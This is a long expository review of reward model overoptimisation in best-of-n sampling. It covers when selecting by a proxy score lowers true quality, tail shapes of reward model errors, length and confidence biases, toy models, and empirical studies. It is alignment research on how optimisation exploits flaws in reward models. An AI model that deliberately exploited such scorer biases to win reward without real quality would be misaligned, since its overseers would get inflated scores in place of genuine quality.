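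But a bias can produce the same scores. Suppose correct answers to a question all sound about equally confident, while wrong answers range from hesitant to very confident, and the reward model gives extra points for confidence. Confident wrong answers then score too high and hesitant ones too low. The errors average zero, and the scores of wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, as in the table. Someone with only the scores and correctness labels couldn't distinguish this from random error. They would have to read the wrong answers at the top of the ranking and check whether they had something in common.

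In the tail-competition model, a larger spread among wrong answers can lower accuracy, but the model doesn't explain what causes that spread.

### What measurements of real reward models show

Kwa and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the tails, using two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and the Starling scores for Llama's text looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

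Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. They concluded that the scores were probably light-tailed.

Newer measurements cover better reward models. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the tail of the scores separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses to each, and found a wide range from light to heavy. It first rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, and it uses "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score close to the maximum. Kwa and colleagues use the term when a few responses score far above the rest. A bounded score can't be heavy-tailed in that sense, so the findings don't conflict.

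*BEACON* (2025) reports that scores from a Nemotron reward model were roughly normal overall, although the scores for some prompts were skewed or had outliers. Yano and colleagues tested several distributions on the scores of six recent reward models, including four from the Skywork series. For wrong answers to maths problems scored by Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a normal distribution was an acceptable fit on 45% of problems, a Student-t on 48%, and a skewed normal on 67%. Allowing for skew therefore improved the fit much more than allowing for heavier tails. But with 10,000 responses per problem, the test provides little evidence about errors rarer than one in 10,000.

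All of these measurements are of scores, while the theorems are about errors, and the two can differ a great deal. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing every score s with e^s would not change any selection, but it would turn normally distributed scores into heavy-tailed ones. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also uses an order-preserving transformation to create a heavy-tailed reward for its experiments. Kwa and colleagues point out that large errors and large gold rewards could cancel, leaving light-tailed scores, though they consider this unlikely. Gui and colleagues did worse than chance when they used the spread of the top scores to predict where a cap on n would help.

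Measuring a reward model's errors directly requires the gold reward, and a stand-in for it has errors of its own. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that if a stronger judge supplies the gold scores, independent noise in that judge appears in the estimated error of every reward model compared with it. A heavy tail in the estimated errors could therefore come from the judge. Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem because every wrong answer has a gold reward of 0. The reward model's scores for wrong answers to a question therefore show how its errors are distributed, on whatever scale the model uses.

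The evidence for unequal spread is stronger than the evidence for heavy tails. Yano and colleagues compared correct and wrong answers for six reward models on three combinations of dataset and language model. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18 cases, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Of the individual problems, 71% met the normal model's condition for a rise followed by a fall.

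That doesn't mean accuracy will fall on 71% of problems at any practical n. One of the Skywork models gave correct answers to school maths problems an average score of 6.4, with a variance of 2.2, and wrong answers an average of 2.5, with a variance of 7.5. Taken at face value, these figures give an n* of about 125. But the wrong answers' scores were skewed towards low values, so much of their extra variance came from answers that scored very badly and had no chance of being selected. Only the upper tail matters for selection, while variance includes the spread in both tails. Over all the problems in the study, accuracy with this reward model still rose from 33% at n = 32 to 39% at n = 8,192, so gains on some problems outweighed any falls on others.

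Kwa and colleagues inferred that error and quality were probably dependent in the falls they knew of, which Gao and colleagues had measured. Light-tailed error that is independent of quality can't cause a fall, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues had tested looked light-tailed. They suggested that responses with large errors may have features that raise the reward model's score but lower the gold reward. They also acknowledged that the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which were OpenAI's own, may have had heavier tails than the open models they had tested.

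## Where gold reward has been seen to fall and where it has not

An early report of a downturn comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Cobbe and colleagues drew many solutions to each school mathematics problem and returned the one ranked highest by a verifier, a reward model trained to predict whether a solution is correct. With a verifier of 6 billion parameters, performance improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then started to decrease. They suggested that a larger search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". Heavy-tailed noise would also fit the curve, as would scores that vary more for wrong solutions than for correct ones.

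Most of the tests used 100 solutions, which gave most of the benefit with a modest amount of compute. Letting the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer gave a further gain. With 100 solutions, it was best to let only the top three to five vote, so the verifier's ranking was still informative near the top at that n.

### A curve fitted to the decline

Gao and colleagues measured the decline in much more detail, using a base policy with 1.2 billion parameters and proxies trained on 90,000 noise-free comparisons. Their formula, mentioned earlier, is d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. They chose it after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of a new experiment with n up to 60,000.

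Plotted against d, the formula gives an upside-down parabola. Its slope is α − 2βd, so gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it is α²/(4β) above the base policy's average. (One caption in the paper calls α/(2β) the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

Because d grows so slowly with n, the decline is gradual. Suppose α and β put the peak at n = 100. The formula then gives these gains over the base policy:

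| n | d | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 86% |
| 100 | 1.90 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 74% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 56% |

Gold reward returns to the base policy's level only when d is twice its value at the peak, which takes about 5 million responses. Sampling past a peak like this wastes computation and loses some of the improvement, but at any practical n gold reward is still higher than with a single response.

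For the same reason, a moderate improvement in the reward model can move the peak beyond the largest n tested. Gao and colleagues found that β shrank smoothly as the proxy reward models grew. If α stayed the same, halving β would double d at the peak and move the peak from n = 100 to about 5 million. An experiment that stopped at n = 10,000 would then show no fall in gold reward.

More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced the decline, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Changing the base policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

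The formula can't hold for every n. Under the formula, gold reward falls without limit as d grows, but best-of-n eventually returns the response the reward model ranks highest, and that response has a fixed gold reward. The formula describes the range that Gao and colleagues measured and perhaps somewhat more.

### Other curves with a reward model as judge

Khalaf and colleagues used the same kind of design with smaller models and got much less regular results. Their gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained 32 proxies, each with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

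With some proxies the gold reward rose and then fell, even when the training labels contained no noise. With others it fell from the start. In a few cases it fell or stayed level at first and then rose at large n. The rise and fall was clearer for proxies trained on fewer comparisons.

The immediate declines are odd. Going from one response to two lowers the average gold reward only if the response the proxy prefers in a random pair is worse on average. But Khalaf and colleagues had trained their proxies to pick the better response from random pairs drawn from the same collection of responses. A proxy that goes wrong at n = 2 has failed at the task it was trained on, so its curve is weak evidence of what happens under strong selection when a reward model ranks ordinary responses well.

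A synthetic experiment with 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post also shows a clear rise and fall in gold reward. This pattern comes from reversing the order of the highest-scoring summaries, so it illustrates the theory but isn't evidence that real reward models behave this way.

Aouad and colleagues used larger and newer models and trained their proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons. They tested the proxies on 128 new prompts, about a third of them on coding, with 8,192 responses to each.

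The close fit between their theory and their measurements, mentioned earlier, applies only to peak height, the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any n up to 8,192. The theory predicts that peak height depends on the square root of ln M, where M is the number of training comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the square root fitted the peaks hardly better than ln M itself, with an R² of 0.992 against 0.990.

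A fit to the peaks can't show what happened after them, because it would be equally good whether gold reward then levelled off at its highest value or dropped sharply. So the close agreement with a theory that predicts a plateau is not evidence against a downturn.

### Falls on questions with checkable answers

When a question has a known answer, the gold reward doesn't depend on another reward model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with an open reward model called OASST. As n grew, accuracy for several base policies rose above that of a single response and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

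They also proved that a reward model with a small average error can still fail at large n. They measured error as the average squared difference between proxy and true reward over the base policy's own responses. Best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely as it was, so the average squared error among the returned responses can be up to n times as large. For example, if the typical error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average squared error is 0.01, and at n = 100 it could rise to 1 among the returned responses, which is the worst possible. This is an upper limit, and it doesn't mean that every reward model gets that bad.

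*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports results for the same reward model, with Llama 3.2 3B as the base policy and n up to 512. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

Independent noise probably can't explain that collapse. It never lowers accuracy below that of a single response, so it could explain an accuracy of 1.7% only if single Llama responses were correct on fewer than 1.7% of the questions. In that case, reaching 17.3% would take at least 11 responses per question, even with a perfect reward model.

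The OASST reward model was a weak guide on these tasks, however. Yu and colleagues also tried ignoring its scores and choosing the response most typical of the base policy's output, as judged by a small network trained to recognise such output. This rule's accuracy peaked higher than the reward model's on all three sets of questions and fell less afterwards.

Whether gold reward falls can depend on the base policy. Yu and colleagues tested three reward models on GSM8K, including a Skywork model with 1 billion parameters, and accuracy declined at large n with all three. Gui and colleagues used the same Skywork model on the same problems, but with 256 answers per problem from a different base policy, Qwen2.5 7B. Accuracy at n = 256 was only 0.7 percentage points below its peak, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gui and colleagues also tested a shorter range of n, which may explain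 some of the difference between the two studies.

Gui and colleagues tested four reward models in this way on both GSM8K and MATH-500, and found no fall that they could distinguish from chance in any of the eight combinations. In Yano and colleagues' maths tests, described earlier, accuracy was higher at n = 8,192 than at n = 32.

Gui and colleagues found a clear fall in accuracy on MATH-500 when they showed a reward model called Tulu the answers without the questions. It peaked at n = 4 and was 6 points lower at n = 256, with a 95% interval of 3.2 to 8.8 points.

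The missing question did not fully explain the fall, because they had also put the answer where the user's message normally goes. When they restored the usual layout and replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", the fall shrank to 0.8 points, which could have been chance. Tulu's training data presumably included few inputs where the user's message was a worked solution. The layout of the input could therefore determine whether the same reward model, scoring the same answers, produced a downturn.

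### Sixty-five pairings of task and reward model

Researchers are more likely to publish a striking downturn than a curve that keeps rising, so individual examples don't show how common downturns are. The audit by Gui and colleagues is better suited to that question. They examined 13 reward models using a public set of responses with correctness labels. The five tasks were competition maths, graduate-level science, general knowledge, following instructions and writing short Python programs. Each task had about 500 prompts, with 32 responses to each prompt, and the responses came from four base policies.

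In 59 of the 65 pairings, the four highest-scoring responses to each prompt were correct at least as often as the average of all 32. In the other six, which all involved the programming task, the top four were correct less often.

| Reward model | Correct–incorrect pairs ranked correctly | Best n | Accuracy lost between best n and n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
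| Nemotron 340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling 7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus showed a clear rise and fall, with its peak at n = 2. Nemotron, InternLM2 7B and Starling lowered accuracy from the start. The losses for Skywork and InternLM2 1.8B were too small to be sure of, given how many pairings the audit covered.

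Four of the six reward models scored the wrong program above the correct one in more than half of the pairs. This is enough to explain why selecting with them does harm, without a special theory of extreme scores. Size didn't prevent the problem, since the four included Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters and was by far the largest of the six.

The results also depended heavily on which model wrote the programs. The top four choices of Eurus were correct 13 points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote the programs, but 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. With Claude 3 Haiku's programs, accuracy also fell by 18 points from its peak to n = 32. The other five reward models also did better than average with some base policies and worse with others.

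Gao and colleagues found that the base policy hardly affected where gold reward peaked, but they compared two sizes of the same model, both trained on the same human demonstrations. A developer who measures a safe n with one base policy can't assume the same n will be safe with another.

The audit covers only n up to 32, so a fault confined to the top 0.1% of responses would hardly show. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues, which kept improving up to n = 400, would have passed an audit of this kind. The 13 reward models also date from 2024 or earlier. Still, the audit shows that early downturns were uncommon among those models and clustered in one kind of task.

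### Few responses decide the end of a curve

Experimenters usually draw one large pool of responses for each prompt, rather than new responses for every value of n. For each smaller n, they average the result over every possible subset of that size, as in the bread example. Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues, and Gui and colleagues all did this. The method has no systematic error and uses the data efficiently, but it becomes less reliable as n approaches the size of the pool.

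A random subset of n responses from a pool of K includes the top-scoring response with probability n/K, and that response wins whenever it is included. At n = K/10, the top response therefore accounts for 10% of the estimate, which is about as precise as an average of 19 independent winners per prompt. At n = K/2, the top response accounts for half of the estimate, which is as precise as an average of three winners. At n = K, the estimate uses only one response per prompt.

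Aouad and colleagues scored more than a million responses, but their estimate at n = 8,192 depends on only 128 of them, one for each prompt. We can roughly estimate the uncertainty using the normal model with equal variances, in which the winner's gold reward varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of about 0.74, on a scale where the gold reward of ordinary responses has a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the average would be about 0.07 for 128 prompts and about 0.03 for the 800 prompts of Khalaf and colleagues. A large fall would still be clear in either experiment, but a slight fall at the end of the curve might be due to chance.

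A smooth downturn in the curve can still be noise. The estimates for n = 4,000 and n = 8,000 come from the same pool and depend largely on the same few responses, so their errors rise and fall together. If the top-scoring responses to several prompts happen to be bad, the right-hand end of the curve bends down smoothly, much as it would if gold reward were really falling. Drawing more responses per prompt while keeping n fixed would help distinguish the two, as would adding more prompts.

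Another error comes from picking out the peak after seeing the curve. The highest of many uncertain estimates is likely to be too high, for the same reason that the winner of best-of-n is likely to be overrated. Even if the true curve is flat, the highest estimate will usually come before the end, so gold reward will appear to fall.

In the maths experiments of Gui and colleagues, accuracy was highest at some n below 256 in seven of the eight combinations where the reward model saw both question and answer. Someone who compared only the highest point with the last would have counted seven downturns, but the differences were between 0.1 and 0.7 points, and the 95% interval for each included zero.

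In calculating those intervals, Gui and colleagues accounted for having chosen the peak after seeing the data. As a second check in the audit, they chose the best n on one half of the prompts and measured the benefit on the other half. Eurus, Starling, InternLM2 7B and Nemotron passed this check, so their losses on the programming task are unlikely to be due to which prompts were sampled.

### Biases that the gold model shares

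The other main problem affects every experiment that uses a reward model as judge, and more prompts and responses would not fix it. If the gold model and the proxy overrate the same kind of response, the gold score will not reflect some of the harm. Gao and colleagues warned that their results might not transfer to real use because "there is substantial correlation between RMs" (reward models).

Suppose the gold model measures true quality correctly except that it adds half a point for each standard deviation of extra length. The proxy also favours length. As n goes from 10 to 1,000, the returned responses become one standard deviation longer and their true quality drops by 0.3. The gold score then rises by 0.2 (0.5 − 0.3), so the experiment would show improvement even though the answers got worse.

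The proxy almost certainly shares some of the gold model's mistakes, because it learns from the gold model's labels. If the gold model prefers long answers, a proxy that learns to prefer them by the same amount has made no error by the experiment's measure. The gold curve falls only because of mistakes the proxy adds to the gold model's own.

Models of the same origin may also share errors that don't come from the labels. Gao and colleagues built both their gold model and their proxies on GPT-3. Aouad and colleagues used a Llama-based gold model and Qwen-based proxies, which should reduce these shared errors. However, the proxies could still copy the gold model's preferences from its labels.

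A flawed gold model can also exaggerate a fall. If it penalises a harmless feature that the proxy rewards, its score will drop as selection picks responses with more of that feature, even though a human reader would see no decline. Wen and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, may include an example, since curves that had been nearly flat fell when the gold model was trained on partly wrong labels.

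Correctness checks avoid most of this, since a wrong answer to a maths problem gets no credit for being long or well presented. The falls that Cobbe and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues found on such problems are therefore the most reliable evidence that best-of-n can make answers worse. For questions with no answer key, the closest equivalent would be to have people judge the selected responses at each n, ideally with length and presentation held equal so that the judges' preferences for either don't distort the comparison.

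## How a reward model's preference for a feature can lower quality

When a reward model favours long or confident answers, the responses it selects at large n tend to be very long or confident. Quality falls as n grows if these responses are worse than those selected at smaller n. Some biases only slow the gains from best-of-n, and others have no effect on selection.

### Biases that cause no downturn

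Adding two points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change which one best-of-n returns. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses such a constant error to show that inaccurate scores alone don't cause a decline in gold reward. The size of the error can differ between prompts.

A favoured feature that is unrelated to quality acts like random noise. Let f be the amount of the feature and q the quality of everything else in the response, both in standard deviations from the average for the prompt. The proxy reward is q + f and the gold reward is q. If q and f are independent and normally distributed, the winner's average gold reward at n = 1,000 is again 2.29, and its average f is also 2.29. If the feature is length, the winning answers get much longer as n grows, but they also get better.

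Gao and colleagues expect a similar result when length and quality merely share a cause. If informative answers tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and selection then favours some long answers that aren't informative. The researchers expect this to look like regressional Goodhart in an experiment.

Wahi describes a real case in which an automated judge's scores rose without any change in quality, although the case involved rewriting a model's instructions instead of choosing among its outputs. The new instructions used the vocabulary that the judge preferred. The share of explanations that passed the judge's check rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

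Even a harmful feature need not cause a downturn. Suppose each unit of f adds b points to the proxy reward and takes c points off the gold reward:

proxy = q + bf

gold = q − cf

With q and f still normal and independent, the average gold reward is a straight-line function of the proxy reward, and

average gold reward at n = m(n) × (1 − bc) / √(1 + b²)

Here m(n) is the average of the highest of n standard normal draws. It keeps growing with n, while the rest of the formula is constant, so the gold reward rises throughout if bc is less than 1 and falls from the start if bc is more than 1. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the gold reward is 0.54, 0.89 and 1.15 at n = 10, 100 and 1,000. If the feature is just as harmful but the reward model rewards it three times as strongly (b = 3), the gold reward is −0.24, −0.40 and −0.51. No values of b and c make the gold reward rise and then fall, even if q and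 f are correlated, because a correlation would change only the constant.

A peak therefore requires a curved relationship or a non-normal distribution, and both are plausible. Aouad and colleagues compared the gold scores for four prompts against a normal distribution and found systematic departures, particularly in the tails.

### A feature that helps up to a point

Length is one example. A one-line answer may leave out something the reader needs, and a very long one may make it hard to find. Gao and colleagues suggest that if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to always score longer answers higher, even though extra length eventually stops helping.

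A small invented example shows how this can produce a peak. Let q and f again be independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with

proxy = q + f

gold = q − 0.4(f² − 1)

The gold reward is highest when a response has an average amount of the feature. It is 0.4 points lower at one standard deviation from the average, 1.6 lower at two and 3.6 lower at three. The reward model's score, however, rises without limit as the feature increases. Subtracting 1 from f² just makes the average gold reward zero at n = 1.

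Take all the responses with proxy reward s. Since q and f contribute equally to the score, each averages s/2 among these responses, with a variance of 1/2. The average of f² is its variance plus the square of its average, or 1/2 + s²/4. Substituting these into the gold reward gives

E[gold | s] = s/2 − 0.4(s²/4 + 1/2 − 1) = 0.2 + s/2 − s²/10

This is an upside-down parabola that peaks at s = 2.5. Only about 4% of responses score above 2.5, and below it a higher score means a better response on average.

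The winner's proxy reward is √2 × M, where M is the highest of n standard normal draws. Its average gold reward is therefore

average gold reward at n = m(n)/√2 − 0.2(E[M²] − 1)

| n | Winner's proxy reward | Gain from q | Loss from f | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.09 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.93 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.79 | −0.06 |

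The gain from q equals the gold reward in the earlier example of pure noise. The loss from f grows roughly with the square of m(n), so it eventually exceeds the gain. The gold reward peaks at about 0.77 near n = 20, and by n = 10,000 the selected response is slightly worse than a single random response.

Measuring the correlation between f and the gold reward across all of the base policy's responses would not reveal this problem. The correlation is exactly zero, because having too little of the feature is as bad as having too much, but selection removes only the responses with too little and keeps those with too much.

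The curve resembles d(α − βd), the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their results, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Since m(n) is roughly proportional to d, the gain is close to a multiple of d and the loss is approximately a multiple of d². The match isn't exact, because the loss divided by d² rises from 0.24 at n = 10 to 0.34 at n = 10,000, while β is constant. The resemblance also doesn't show that a feature like this caused the falls that Gao and colleagues measured, since other kinds of error can produce a similar curve. They expected failures outside the reward model's training data to account for most of β, but they did not identify the features involved.

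The location of the peak depends heavily on how strong the harm is. Replacing 0.4 with 0.1 in the example moves the peak to hundreds of billions of responses. So even if a feature is harmful in excess and the reward model favours it without limit, gold reward may not fall in any practical experiment.

### A harmful feature with a long tail

A downturn can also occur when each unit of the feature does the same harm, if very large amounts of the feature are common enough. Suppose the proxy reward is q + f and the gold reward is q − 0.2f, where q is quality and f is the amount of the feature. The table compares a normally distributed f with an exponentially distributed f, shifted to have the same mean and variance. In both cases, q is normally distributed.

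| n | Gold reward, normal feature | Gold reward, exponential feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.42 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1.83 | −0.20 |
| 10,000 | 2.18 | −0.66 |

Under the exponential distribution, a value of f one point higher is always 2.7 times as rare, while for q this factor grows with each point. So at high scores, nearly all extra proxy reward comes from f. The winner's average q levels off at 1, while its f keeps growing, and each point of f lowers the gold reward by 0.2.

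Tails no heavier than exponential count as light here. With a heavy-tailed feature, gold reward falls even faster at large n. Heavy-tailed noise that is independent of quality can lower gold reward only to the base policy's average, but a heavy-tailed harmful feature can lower it well below that.

Response length could plausibly behave like this if most answers to a prompt are short and a few are extremely long. But developers usually cap answer length, which would limit how far the gold reward could fall.

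### A few bad responses with very high scores

Wahi gives an exact example with just five possible outputs and two faulty reward models, proxy A and proxy B.

| Output | Share of base policy's responses | Gold reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

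Proxy A is nearly right about the three common outputs but gives its highest scores to two rare and mediocre ones. The average gold reward is 0.31 for a single response and peaks at 0.68 at n = 8, when output c wins most often. As n grows further, d and then e win most often. The average gold reward falls to 0.29 by n = 100 and approaches 0.10, the gold reward of e.

Proxy A correctly ranks 94% of randomly drawn pairs of different outputs, yet best-of-100 with it is slightly worse than no selection. A developer who relied on pairwise accuracy would wrongly think it was an excellent reward model.

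Proxy B's largest error is also 0.9, but it affects the most common output. Selecting with proxy B lowers the gold reward immediately, from 0.31 to 0.18 at n = 2, and the gold reward approaches zero as n grows. The size of the largest error therefore doesn't determine the shape of the curve. The gold reward rises before it falls only if the overrated responses are rare enough for selection to find better ones first.

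As with the unequal spread described earlier, the scores alone don't show whether proxy A's defect is a bias or random error. That depends on whether d and e share a feature that the reward model favours.

### Why a small average error is no protection

Huang and colleagues prove a general limit on the harm that errors like these can do. Let ε be the typical error of the reward model over the base policy's responses, defined as the square root of the average squared error. For gold rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, the gold reward of best-of-n falls short of a better policy's by at most about

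C × ln(1/ε) / n + √(nε²)

C measures how much more likely the base policy's good responses would have to become to match the better policy. Suppose one in ten of the base policy's answers is correct, and the better policy samples at random from those correct answers. Then C is 10. The bound applies once n is somewhat larger than C.

The first term covers the risk that the n draws contain no good response, and it shrinks as n grows. The second covers the reward model's errors, and it grows with n because selection can multiply the average squared error by up to n. The two terms balance when n is roughly proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so n can be larger when the reward model is more accurate.

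They also prove that the second term can't be improved in general. For any small ε and almost any n, some combination of base policy and reward model loses nearly that much. In the proof, the reward model's errors are on responses that the base policy rarely writes.

Suppose 99% of responses have a gold reward of 0.80 and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1% have a gold reward of 0.31, but the reward model gives them 0.81. The root-mean-square error is only 0.05 because so few responses are misscored. At n = 100, there is a 63% chance that the sample contains at least one of these bad responses, in which case best-of-n selects one of them. The average gold reward of the selected response falls from 0.795 at n = 1 to 0.49. If the reward model were instead wrong by 0.05 on every response, the selected response's gold reward could never be more than 0.1 below the best in the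 sample.

The bound only limits how bad the result can be, so it doesn't predict a downturn, and it doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones. At n = 8,192, it allows a complete loss of reward unless the typical error is below about 0.01. But when Huang and colleagues ran best-of-8,192 on school maths problems with the language model Phi-3-Mini, the results depended on the reward model. Compared with a single response, accuracy was 5.6% lower with OASST and 13.1% higher with ArmoRM.

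### Features that crowd out other qualities

In the examples so far, we assumed that a feature does harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes one way the harm can arise. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. An optimiser then maximises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

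Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The system's proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system trades diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement, the total rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. The proxy can still go higher, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are both at 7.07 and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

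Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimiser could reduce an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one the proxy counts. They also show that the final outcome can be arbitrarily bad when every sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Trading omitted attributes for counted ones typically improves the outcome at first because the counted ones are scarce, but the trade gets worse as they become plentiful.

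The same thing could happen in a 300-word answer. Suppose the reward model favours clear headings and reassurance but ignores caveats. A little structure and reassurance may improve the answer by replacing repetition. Beyond some point, they displace facts and caveats that the reader needs. Quality would then rise at first and later fall as the feature increases, as in the worked example. Gao and colleagues also noted that the curves they measured are very similar to those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy models.

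Omitting a quality from the proxy, however, lowers the gold reward only if there is a trade-off, among high-scoring responses, between that quality and what the reward model scores. If the two are unrelated, the winner has an average amount of the omitted quality and the gold reward still rises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a trade-off everywhere, but a well-informed answer may be more accurate, clearer and more complete than a poor one of the same length. Their result about arbitrarily large losses also doesn't carry over to best-of-n, which can only return answers that the base policy writes.

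### What it takes to blame a feature

These models show that a preference for a feature could cause a downturn. To claim that it did so in a particular experiment, a researcher has to establish three things:

1. The reward model favours the feature when the content stays the same.
2. The feature becomes more common in the returned responses as n grows.
3. That growth accounts for the fall in gold reward.

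Long responses may also be better informed or better written than short ones, so comparing their average scores won't establish that the reward model favours length. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to rewrite each response, with instructions to change only the feature being tested. But rewriting introduces other changes. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always corrected typos, whatever feature it was changing. *RATE* therefore has the model rewrite the result to restore the original feature, and compares the scores of the two rewrites. Both contain the model's usual unintended changes, so the effects of those changes on the scores tend to cancel out.

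Suppose a reward model gives a long answer with typos a score of 1.0. A shortened version without the typos scores 1.1, and lengthening that version raises the score to 1.4. Comparing the original with the short version suggests that the reward model slightly prefers short answers, but it scores the longer of the two rewrites 0.3 higher.

The method works if the rewriter's other changes are equally likely whether it is adding or removing the feature, and if they simply add to or subtract from the score. Length could violate the first condition, since a rewriter may add facts when asked for a longer answer but removes them when asked for a shorter one. Reber and colleagues also found that adding a feature to responses that lack it can have a very different effect from removing it from responses that have it. Best-of-n depends on the effect among responses near the top of the ranking.

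A real preference may be too weak to affect selection much. In the straight-line model with b = 0.1, the winner at n = 1,000 has only 0.32 standard deviations more of the feature than an ordinary response. A feature can also become more common when the reward model doesn't favour it. If good answers to a question tend to be long, best-of-n sampling will select longer answers as n grows, even with a perfect reward model.

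Checking the returned responses can rule out a feature as the cause of a fall in quality. When Gui and colleagues gave the Tulu reward model maths answers without the questions, accuracy fell at large n. The answers the model ranked in the top 1% were slightly shorter than the rest, so a preference for longer answers can't explain that fall.

Showing that a feature accounts for a fall in gold reward is harder. In the programming task that Gui and colleagues examined, the incorrect programs near the top of the rankings were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to include a written description of what the code did. The researchers call these differences "descriptive, not causal". The reward models may have favoured length, descriptions, or something else that these programs had in common.

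In the worked example with the curved feature, the gold reward has a net fall of 0.38 between n = 10 and n = 1,000. Improvements in q add 1.20, and the growth in f subtracts 1.58. These effects are harder to separate in real responses, but researchers can remove the reward model's preference for the feature and select again from the same responses. In the example, selecting on q alone would raise the gold reward at n = 1,000 from 0.37 to 3.24.

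Without a test like that, a researcher could easily blame the wrong feature. Suppose a reward model has a harmless preference for long answers, and its scores are most erratic for bad answers. As n grows, the returned answers get longer and eventually get worse, but removing the preference for length would not stop the decline.

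## Evidence that selection favours length at the expense of quality

Researchers have studied length more than most other features that a reward model might overrate, partly because a word count is enough to measure it. Attributing a fall in gold reward to length requires evidence that reward models score longer responses higher, that the selected responses get longer as n grows, and that the added length makes them worse. There is less evidence for the second step than for the first, and less still for the third.

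### How closely scores follow length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the better of two technical answers was the one with more upvotes from users. In RLCD, a language model wrote a deliberately good and a deliberately poor reply in each conversation. The researchers then drew eight answers to each prompt and calculated the correlation between their scores and lengths separately for each prompt.

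| Comparisons | Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The training data favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models' scores followed length closely. On WebGPT, length accounted for about half of the variance in scores among answers to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small number of easy examples were responsible. The reward models learned little from most pairs, and in most of the pairs they became confident about, the longer answer was the preferred one. When a reward model was confidently wrong about a pair, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher.

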